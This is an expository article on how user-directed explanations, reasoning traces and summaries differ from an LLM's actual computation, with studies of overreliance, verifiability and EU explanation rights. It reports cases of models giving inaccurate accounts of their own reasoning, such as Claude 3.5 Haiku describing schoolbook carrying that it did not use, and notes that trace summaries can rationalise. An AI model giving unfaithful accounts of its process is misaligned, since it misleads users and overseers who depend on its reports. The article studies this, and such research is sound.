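# Explaining an AI model's answer to its user, and how that differs from showing the model's intermediate reasoning

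## What an explanation, a reasoning trace and the model's computation are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces the next one. A program adds that token to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Users often also want to know why the answer is right, or how the model arrived at it. Developers offer several kinds of text that seem to provide this information.

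A user-directed explanation is text written for a particular reader and purpose, either as part of the answer or on request. Developers train reasoning models to write intermediate tokens before the answer, and a reasoning trace consists of all those tokens as the model produced them. Some products instead show a reasoning summary, which is a shorter text made from the trace. None of these texts is a record of what went on inside the network, but readers can easily mistake them for one because they tend to be in fluent first-person English.

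### The computation and the three texts

In each run of the network, the tokens pass through a stack of layers as long lists of numbers. Some layers move information between positions in the text, and others process it in place. Training adjusts the network to improve its output by the developer's measure, regardless of whether a person could follow the steps in between, so researchers have to reconstruct those steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reconstructed some of them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin" without writing any steps. Inside the network they found a cluster of active components that represented Texas. When they suppressed that cluster and switched on the one for California, the output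 changed to "Sacramento", which showed that the network had identified the state as an unwritten intermediate step.

The same network writes the reasoning trace, and the trace's first reader is the network itself, on its next run. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put this in a formula:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, and $\oplus$ means appending the new token to the sequence. Only the sequence carries over from one run to the next. In practice the software caches some intermediate values to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the tokens. The paper's analogy is a person who must solve a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds, and who may add one word before each reset. They would write down whatever they needed for the next ten seconds. They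 might do several sums in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else could read.

Training usually rewards the trace only through the answer it leads to. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model generates a trace and an answer, a verifier checks the answer, and an update makes sequences that end in right answers more likely, whatever the trace contained. DeepSeek's R1 is one exception. The Chinese company first trained a model, R1-Zero, whose traces mixed English and Chinese, and then added data and filtering steps for the released version, R1, partly to stop this. These steps made the traces easier to read but did not ensure that they reflected the computation more accurately.

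Kambhampati and colleagues contrast R1, which shows its reasoning traces in full, with OpenAI's o1, which hides them and sometimes offers a "sanitized summary/rationalization" instead. Such summaries are written for the user, often by a second model. If it is a general-purpose chat model, it has been trained to produce text that people rate highly. The second model has only the trace to work from, so any mismatch between the trace and the first model's computation carries over into the summary. It can also leave out parts of the trace.

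The model that gave the answer normally also writes the user-directed explanation. Training on the answer rewards text that an outside reader can use as a solution to the request, and Levy and colleagues treat this as the functional difference between answer and trace. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have helped to produce the answer, but steps written before the result, in the trace or in the answer itself, are part of the network's input when it produces that result.

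### One scheduling problem in every form

The following example is invented. A user has a room from 9:00 to 11:00 and asks in what order to hold three meetings: a budget meeting of 40 minutes that must end by 10:00, an interview of 50 minutes "by 10:45", and a review of 30 minutes at any time. The model answers: budget, interview, review. Its reasoning trace might read:

> Okay. 40 + 50 + 30 = 120, room is 9 to 11, also 120, no slack. Interview first? 9:00–9:50, then budget 9:50–10:30, no, budget has to end by 10. Budget first, 9:00–9:40. Review 9:40–10:10, interview 10:10–11:00. Hmm, interview "by 10:45". Start by or end by? Probably end. Then that fails. Swap: interview 9:40–10:30, review 10:30–11:00. Good.

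A reasoning summary of it:

> Added up the durations, compared several orders and chose one that meets both deadlines.

An explanation written for the user:

> The meetings fill the two hours exactly, so there can be no gaps. The budget meeting has to go first, because after either of the others it would run past 10:00. The interview has to go second, because in last place it would end at 11:00. I took "by 10:45" to mean that the interview must end by then. If you meant that it must start by then, you could also swap the last two meetings.

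And a reply to the further question of how the model worked this out:

> I sorted the meetings by deadline, earliest first, and then checked that they fit.

The computation can't be printed here because it is an enormous amount of arithmetic on unlabeled numbers. The summary is short but of little use to this user, because it omits the doubt over "by 10:45", the only part of the trace the user could act on. The explanation keeps that doubt and leaves out the false starts, which nobody needs for checking the timetable.

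### Justification and process account

Of the last two texts in the example, the first is a justification. It gives reasons why the answer is right, and the user can check each one against a clock. The second is a process account, a claim about why the model gave that answer. Sorting by deadline is a good method and gives the same order, but in the trace the model put the interview first and reached the right order after two failures. The trace doesn't prove how the model chose the order either, because its layers might have settled on one before it wrote the first "Okay". Still, if a user took the reply as a description of how the model worked, nothing else the model wrote would support that reading.

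Lindsey and colleagues found a real example of this in an addition problem. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens to get 9. That method correctly justifies the answer, but as far as the researchers could tell from the network, the model had not used it.

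Their method replaces parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret, built from some 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They then trace how the features influence one another on a given input. For 36 + 59 they found two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digit. A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated what amounts to an entry in a memorised table, which led to a sum ending in 5. The two paths together gave 95, and no step corresponded to carrying a 1. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the exchange that included the question about method, tracing back from the answer 95, they found the same set of features.

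The table entry was also active in a list of academic references, where there was no explicit sum but the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the model's output changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path causally affects the output and is not just an artefact of the researchers' labels.

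Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training to predict text produced the circuits that add, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

It is unclear how far the case generalises. The researchers got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, they chose their examples from those successes, and the readable approximation captures only part of the original network. Other models may also add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Carrying the 1 would be a poor description of that procedure too. The case does show that a text can soundly justify an answer while giving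 a false account of how the model reached it. A reader cannot detect this from the text, because every line of it is correct arithmetic.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text reports what determined the model's answer. Plausibility is the degree to which a text convinces its reader, whether or not it is true. The explanation about carrying is highly plausible but unfaithful. An account of the two paths would be much more faithful, but most people would find it odd. Faithfulness also doesn't make an answer good, since "I guessed" may be an entirely faithful report.

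Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems, to show how a written sequence can be indispensable to a result and still fail to explain it. The sequence starts with $C_0 = 1$ and continues by the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

A program might calculate 42 by writing down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 in turn and reading the list back in as it goes. It needs every one of those numbers, but nobody would call the list an explanation of 42, because it leaves out the rule that produces the numbers. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and an onlooker would misread every entry, even though the program would still reach the right answer.

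Levy and colleagues conclude from this and from a survey of experiments that the text of a trace is not a faithful explanation of the computation. The Catalan argument on its own supports only the weaker claim that a trace can serve its purpose without being faithful. A model that learned from human writing may well use words in their ordinary sense much of the time, and experiments are needed to find out how often its traces leave out what mattered.

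An explanation's persuasiveness is poor evidence of whether it describes what produced the answer. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes this point about using language models to explain people's decisions. Suppose one system predicts a person's choice and a second, told only the choice, writes a persuasive story about it. If readers find that story as good as the explanation being tested, their approval does not show that the explanation tracks the source of the decision. The same test applies to a model's account of its own answer. People would not always pass it either. Wang cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

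### Two things called "chain of thought"

Much of the evidence on faithfulness is about "chain of thought", a phrase with two meanings. The older meaning is the short steps a model writes in its visible answer because the prompt contains worked examples or an instruction such as "let's think step by step". The newer meaning is the reasoning trace of a reasoning model, which can run for pages even on a simple problem. Levy and colleagues call both "reasoning tokens", which is reasonable for their purpose because both become input to the next run of the network in the same way.

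Short visible steps are part of the answer, so the training that shapes answers for readers shapes them too. A reasoning trace is separate from the answer, and training mostly leaves its wording alone as long as the answer is right. The trace also has room for abandoned attempts and second thoughts, as in the scheduling example. Someone deciding what to show users therefore can't infer much about one from a failure rate measured on the other until both have been measured.

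A study's date helps show whether it tested reasoning models' traces or short prompted steps. Kambhampati and colleagues date reasoning models from o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. People still cite the 2023 experiments by Turpin and by Lanham and their colleagues against reasoning traces, but those experiments must have dealt with short prompted steps. A later date doesn't settle the question, because the examples of faithful and unfaithful chains of thought that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025 are steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's visible responses.

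### What the expert systems printed

The difference between a record of steps and an explanation is much older than language models. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that gave specialist advice by applying hand-written rules. MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections, could answer "why" and "how" questions by displaying the rules it was using. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept such a program if it could explain its actions, and that it would not have to imitate human thinking to do so.

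Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, showed that displaying a program's steps can leave out the reasons for them. His test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. The program's explanations were English translations of its own code. For a patient with a thyroid disorder, it would print: "I SET THE FACTOR OF REDUCTION DUE TO MYXEDEMA TO 0.67." Other lines described adding the disorder to one list and removing it from another, which was bookkeeping that a doctor had no use for. The program never stated why the disorder called for a lower dose. It could not, because the programmers knew the reason but had not put it in the code, which ran correctly without it. Swartout compares this to following a recipe, since one can bake the cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

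In informal trials in 1979, he also listened as medical students and fellows ran the program and asked him questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure. Others asked for a justification ("Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?"), and some could not tell what the program's own questions meant. Translated code could explain only how a figure was calculated.

Swartout addressed this by having a second program write the advisor from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and record how it derived each part. When a user asked why the advisor needed a potassium reading, the system could explain that low potassium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. This justification came from the record of how the advisor was built, not from the steps the advisor executed.

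Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that traces suited the engineers who maintained a system, but that an effective explanation for anyone else often had to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add further knowledge of the subject. They treated explaining as a problem to solve in its own right. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, separates the "line of reasoning" that the system followed from the "line of explanation" built afterwards. He suggests that the explanation could substitute a simpler method if the real one was too complicated for a particular user. The carrying explanation for 36 + 59 is a substitution of this kind, except that no designer chose it.

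The drawback is that the explainer, in Wick's words, reconstructs "plausible connections" between parts of the reasoning. A substituted method may justify the answer very well, but a user would be mistaken to think it describes how the system reached that answer. Engineers of that period could at least fall back on the trace, which was a translation of the code and so was bound to agree with it, whereas a language model's trace is not guaranteed to match the model's computation.

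### Reliance and calibrated trust

Swartout wanted explanations partly so that a doctor could notice when a case was beyond the program's abilities. In current terms, reliance is accepting the model's answer or acting on it, and overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the chance that the answer is right, so an explanation that makes every answer equally more convincing does not improve calibration. Levy and colleagues warn that reasoning text can have this effect, because its appearance of systematic deliberation can raise confidence without giving grounds for it.

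Suppose the model in the scheduling example had taken "by 10:45" to mean when the interview must start, and had scheduled it last, from 10:10 to 11:00. Its summary could still have said, in the same words, that both deadlines were met. If the user meant that the interview must end by 10:45, the timetable would have been wrong and the summary falsely reassuring. An explanation that stated how the model had read the phrase would have given the user a reason to doubt the answer.

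## Deciding whether the user needs an explanation, and what for

The user with the misread timetable needed to check an answer. Another user might want to learn how to order meetings without help, and a candidate whose interview the model had left out might want to dispute the result. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines utility as how far an explanation helps its user achieve a goal, and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Nobody can judge utility without knowing the goal. The common goals are checking the answer, learning to do the task, predicting how the system will behave later, contesting a decision and choosing what to do next. Each goal needs a different explanation, though some users with each goal are better served by the answer alone.

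### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Their standard of success is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. This requires the person to accept the AI's right answers and replace its wrong ones.

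Fok and Weld's main example is a maze in which the AI claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Given only the claim, a person can either trust it or search the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses any walls, which is much quicker than searching. People can then search only the mazes where the AI's path fails. Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast.

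In principle, even an inaccurate system can be useful in this way. Suppose an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people always tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts its correct answers and classifies the rest unaided, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

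What the explanation must contain depends on the exact question. In a maze, a line that crosses a wall proves that this route fails, but another may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need the shortest path to each. The same format can also be enough for one question but not for another. A user can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that says so. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

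An explanation can help a user check an answer even if it isn't faithful. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59 was unfaithful, but anyone can use it to confirm that the sum is 95. A printout of every weight in a large linear model would be faithful but nearly useless for checking one result.

An answer without an explanation is better when the user can test it directly, for example by trying a suggested printer setting. It may also be better when no explanation could show whether the answer is correct. Whether a borrower will repay a loan depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so a list of the factors behind a prediction can't verify it.

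Sometimes it is sensible to defer to the AI. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. They call this strategy-graded reliance because the decision is judged by what the person could expect beforehand. Most experiments grade reliance by the outcome instead, so some of the overreliance they count may be reasonable deference to an answer that happened to be wrong.

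### What the experiments found

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not enable verification, and the team of person and AI did not outperform both of its members. In three more the team did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, the explanations enabled verification and the team outperformed both members. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enable verification" after the results had been reported. One of the five, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful, because an earlier paper that both of them co-wrote listed it among those where the team did not outperform both members, and noted that it gave no exact accuracy for the AI on the questions used.

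That earlier paper, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), pointed out that explanations had improved people's accuracy in previous studies mainly where the AI was much more accurate than they were, so people would have improved by copying it blindly. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It correctly classified 84% of beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and correctly answered 65% of logic questions from the American law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, either highlighted passages in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

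On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate. They reached 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights for the recommended answer were added. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the other two, but they changed which questions people got right. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On book reviews, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 5%, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious and participants had learned to be wary.

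The logic questions are the closest of the three to what a language model does. One of the researchers condensed a test-preparation book's explanations for the correct options and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone. A participant could check an argument only by working through the question, which was the effort the AI was supposed to save.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a much larger effect from wrong advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who were immediately shown its advice and explanation chose the right ingredient 8% of the time and the AI's wrong ingredient 64%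 of the time.

The researchers also tried three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before following the advice. Participants had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, participants using these designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, and overreliance fell to 48%. They still did much worse on those questions than people without the AI, although over all questions people did better with the AI than without it (56–57% against 42%).

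No group in this experiment saw advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations. The explanations were also poorly suited to finding this AI's errors, which happened when it failed to recognise an ingredient. A careful user could have compared the displayed list of recognised ingredients with the photograph. But the AI's reasons were about flavour and how much a substitute would reduce carbohydrates, which wouldn't alert anyone to a missing ingredient.

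*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that people engage with an explanation when the likely benefit is worth the effort. If reading it is about as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn as a line, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

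The line reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but had no detectable effect in small mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). The estimated difference in the 50 by 50 mazes was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (not percentage points), with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. The estimate for medium mazes was 0.92, with an interval from −0.31 to 2.08, so the line could still have had an effect there.

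Vasconcelos and colleagues also gave some participants the same path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). Those participants overrelied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. The directions were harder to use because people had to trace them onto the maze themselves. In an exploratory test, the part of the line after an illegal crossing turned blue, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, so the true rate of overreliance may well be above zero.

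The results also supported the benefit side of the theory. Overreliance fell when participants earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. In another experiment, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They valued the line about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 credits more than the written directions.

These results are good evidence that the effort needed to check an answer matters, but the conditions were unusually favorable to explanations. Every wrong answer came with a visible violation of the rules, and the stakes were low. A language model, by contrast, can write a coherent argument for a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with answers prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity.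 People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. The explanations justified the answers rather than describing how they were produced.

The wider literature gives little reason to expect explanations to help by default. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. This result is compatible with Fok and Weld's theory, because the average covers many kinds of explanation, most of which may have done little to make the AI's answers easier to check.

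### When an explanation is worth the reading time

A rough calculation can help a designer decide whether to show an explanation for checking. The explanation is worth reading if

$$p\,\Delta d\,L-(1-p)\,\Delta f\,F>c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $\Delta d$ is how much the explanation adds to the chance of catching an error, and $L$ is the loss the user avoids by catching it. The second term is the loss from false alarms, where $\Delta f$ is how much the explanation adds to the chance of rejecting a right answer and $F$ is the loss from that rejection. The time it takes to read the explanation is $c$.

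The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose an undetected error wastes 60 minutes and the explanation raises the chance of catching it by 0.3. It also raises the chance of rejecting a right answer by 0.05, which wastes 10 minutes, and it takes one minute to read. The condition becomes

$$18p-0.5(1-p)>1$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 8%. At an error rate of 20%, the explanation saves the user 2.2 minutes per answer on average. At 5%, it costs them a little over half a minute.

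If the model improves and nothing else changes, the case for the explanation gets weaker. Below an error rate of about 2.7%, the explanation would lose time even if reading it took none, because false alarms would take up more time than the caught errors save. At 1%, even an explanation that raised the chance of catching an error from zero to certainty would not save enough time to justify a minute's reading.

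But people may give a better model larger tasks, which raises $L$. With ten hours at stake instead of one, the same explanation is worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower $\Delta d$. $p$ should be the chance of error for the specific answer, as far as anyone can estimate it. A model that is wrong 2% of the time overall might be wrong 15% of the time on tax questions, and a designer could show explanations only for those.

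Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by adding the case for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer may still be unable to find the right one, so a realistic estimate of $L$ should include the effort of correcting the error.

$\Delta d$ and $\Delta f$ are the hardest numbers to estimate, and they can be negative. An explanation that merely persuades makes people catch fewer errors but also reject fewer right answers. Suppose it lowers the chance of catching an error by 0.1 and the chance of rejecting a right answer by 0.05. In the example, it then saves at most half a minute, and only if the model is never wrong, but it takes a minute to read.

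### Learning to do the task

A learner needs a method that works on other problems, explained at a level they can follow. Carrying the 1 is a good addition method to teach a child, whether or not the model uses it. A reasoning trace full of abandoned attempts would usually be a bad lesson, unless the learner wants to see how someone recovers from mistakes.

Learners also need to do some of the work themselves. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred easy, passive instruction and believed they learned more from it, but tests showed they learned more from harder, active instruction. So a student who says an explanation was clear may have learned little from it. It may be better to ask the student to try first, then explain only the step that went wrong.

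An answer without an explanation can also help learners check their work after they have tried a problem. And many users don't want to learn. Someone who has to convert a file from an old format just once wants the converted file, and a lesson would only delay them.

### Predicting what the system will do later

Someone who will use a system repeatedly wants to know when it is likely to fail, and for that they need a faithful account of how it reached its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung as its reason. The diagnosis may be correct for this patient, but the highlight gives the user reason to worry about the next one. A polished justification based on the patient's symptoms would hide the problem.

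Such an explanation should also state what would change the result. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input. For instance, a model might say it rejected a supplier because of late deliveries. If it would also reject that supplier with a perfect delivery record, the explanation has given the user a false expectation.

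When a user is deciding whether to rely on an answer, a record of the system's past performance is often more useful than an explanation of that answer. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure tends to fail in snow, so they can override it without an explanation for each picture. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. In such cases, a system could give the answer without an explanation and separately provide an accurate list of the situations in which it is known to fail.

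### Contesting a decision

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about them affected the decision, and how, so that they can correct errors or object to how the decision-maker used the facts. A justification composed afterwards is dangerous here because it may give good reasons for the decision while leaving out the one the person could have challenged.

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough.

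The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view and contest the decision. They can't do that if they don't understand how the decision was made.

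The Court indicated that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell a customer, "With two years at your current address instead of three months, the system would have approved the contract." This is short and gives the customer something to dispute, such as a wrong moving date. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

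The case was about credit scoring, so applying it to language models is an inference. If a company used a reasoning model to make such a decision, giving the customer the full reasoning trace would probably fail for the same reason as the description of every step. The trace would also be questionable as an account of the procedure "actually applied", since it may not match the model's computation. A fluent summary would be brief enough, but it would not meet the requirement to explain the procedure actually applied.

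The GDPR provision chiefly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person uses the system's output. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not to critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 allows for legal exceptions, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

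Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. Organisations should check in the consolidated text how this affects requests under Article 86.

Most answers from a chatbot fall outside these rules. Even someone with a grievance may need something else more than an explanation. If a fraud filter blocks a bank card by mistake, a quick way to unblock it helps the customer more than an explanation of the filter's logic, though they may want that explanation if it happens again.

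### Choosing what to do next

A user who has to act on an answer needs to know what it depends on and what would change it. In the scheduling example, the useful sentence was the one about swapping the last two meetings if "by 10:45" referred to the start of the interview. The potassium explanation from Swartout's digitalis program was useful to doctors in the same way, and neither had to list every step behind the advice.

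Helping the user act can conflict with helping them check the answer. Kim and colleagues found that people rated answers with explanations or sources as more actionable and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. Skipping that question saves time if the answer is right, but if the answer is wrong, asking it might have exposed the error. An explanation meant to guide action should therefore name the assumption the user most needs to confirm before acting.

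The answer alone is enough when the user has only one option, or when the answer is easy and harmless to try. A driver who asks which exit to take needs the number before reaching the exit, and can ask about the alternatives later.

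## Measuring whether an explanation helps

An explanation helps users check answers if it leads them to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones. Many studies instead ask users how much they trust the system, how satisfied they are, or how helpful they found the explanation. An average rating can't show whether users trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned against relying on such ratings in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), published before chatbots were in wide use.

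In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations raised people's ratings of their own confidence without improving their accuracy. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Participants chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation (a text by a language model or a heat map of the picture), and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (3.66 before, 3.61 after) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

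Ratings sometimes agree with performance. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw explanations by ChatGPT-5 gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and they were also the most accurate, which the ratings alone could not have shown.

### Acceptance, discrimination and leniency

The basic measurements are two rates. Let $a_R$ be the share of the AI's right answers that users accept, and $a_W$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Discrimination is the difference:

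$$D = a_R - a_W$$

Someone who accepts everything has a discrimination of zero, and so does someone who tosses a coin. If $p$ is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, the share of answers a user judges correctly is

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\,a_R + p\,(1-a_W)$$

When half the answers are wrong, this comes to ½ + D/2.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 46 of which it got right and 76 wrong. One form of AI assistance made people much more accurate on the first group but not meaningfully more accurate on the second. In the law school experiment, ChatGPT-5's explanations improved accuracy in both cases. People who saw them accepted 89.2% of right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, they found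 the right option 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. The result is promising, but each group had only 20 people.

The drawback of $D$ is that it shrinks when people accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, even if they are as good as ever at telling right from wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates the two. It assumes that each answer gives the user some impression of how right it seems. These impressions vary, but on average right answers seem more right than wrong ones. The user accepts an answer if the impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Leniency, written λ here, is how low the user sets the threshold:

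$$d' = z(a_R) - z(a_W), \qquad \lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(a_R) + z(a_W)\,]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A d′ of zero means the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. λ is positive when the user tends to accept answers and negative when the user tends to reject them.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply these formulas to people taking advice from AI, with the sign for leniency reversed. They count only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, because agreeing with an AI that gave the same answer doesn't show reliance. Across ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. People were fairly strict, which lowered their accuracy. In a task about fake hotel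 reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51%, so they would have gained by accepting more of its advice, even without getting better at judging it.

Four of those datasets also included explanations, in 16 conditions with over 50,000 decisions. Adding explanations did not consistently raise or lower d′ or leniency. But most of these explanations highlighted words or parts of images, so the result is only weak evidence about the fluent text that language models write.

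When a study shows each person only a few answers, someone may accept all four right ones, which gives an $a_R$ of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9. The formula for d′ also assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers vary equally. If they don't, d′ can change merely because people become more lenient. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative that doesn't need this assumption. It uses confidence ratings to calculate the area under a curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one.

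### A test of traces, summaries and explanations

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the main kinds of text that chatbots show. They gave high school graduates physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1.

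There were five conditions, with 25 participants assigned to each:

- the answer only;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a reasoning summary by a second model, GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, for which another model, DeepSeek V3, had to say why the answer was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

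Each participant saw eight problems, and R1's answer was wrong on four of them. For each problem, participants first said whether they knew the answer, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. After seeing R1's answer and any accompanying text, they judged whether the answer was correct. They received $3.00 for taking part and another 25 cents for each correct judgment.

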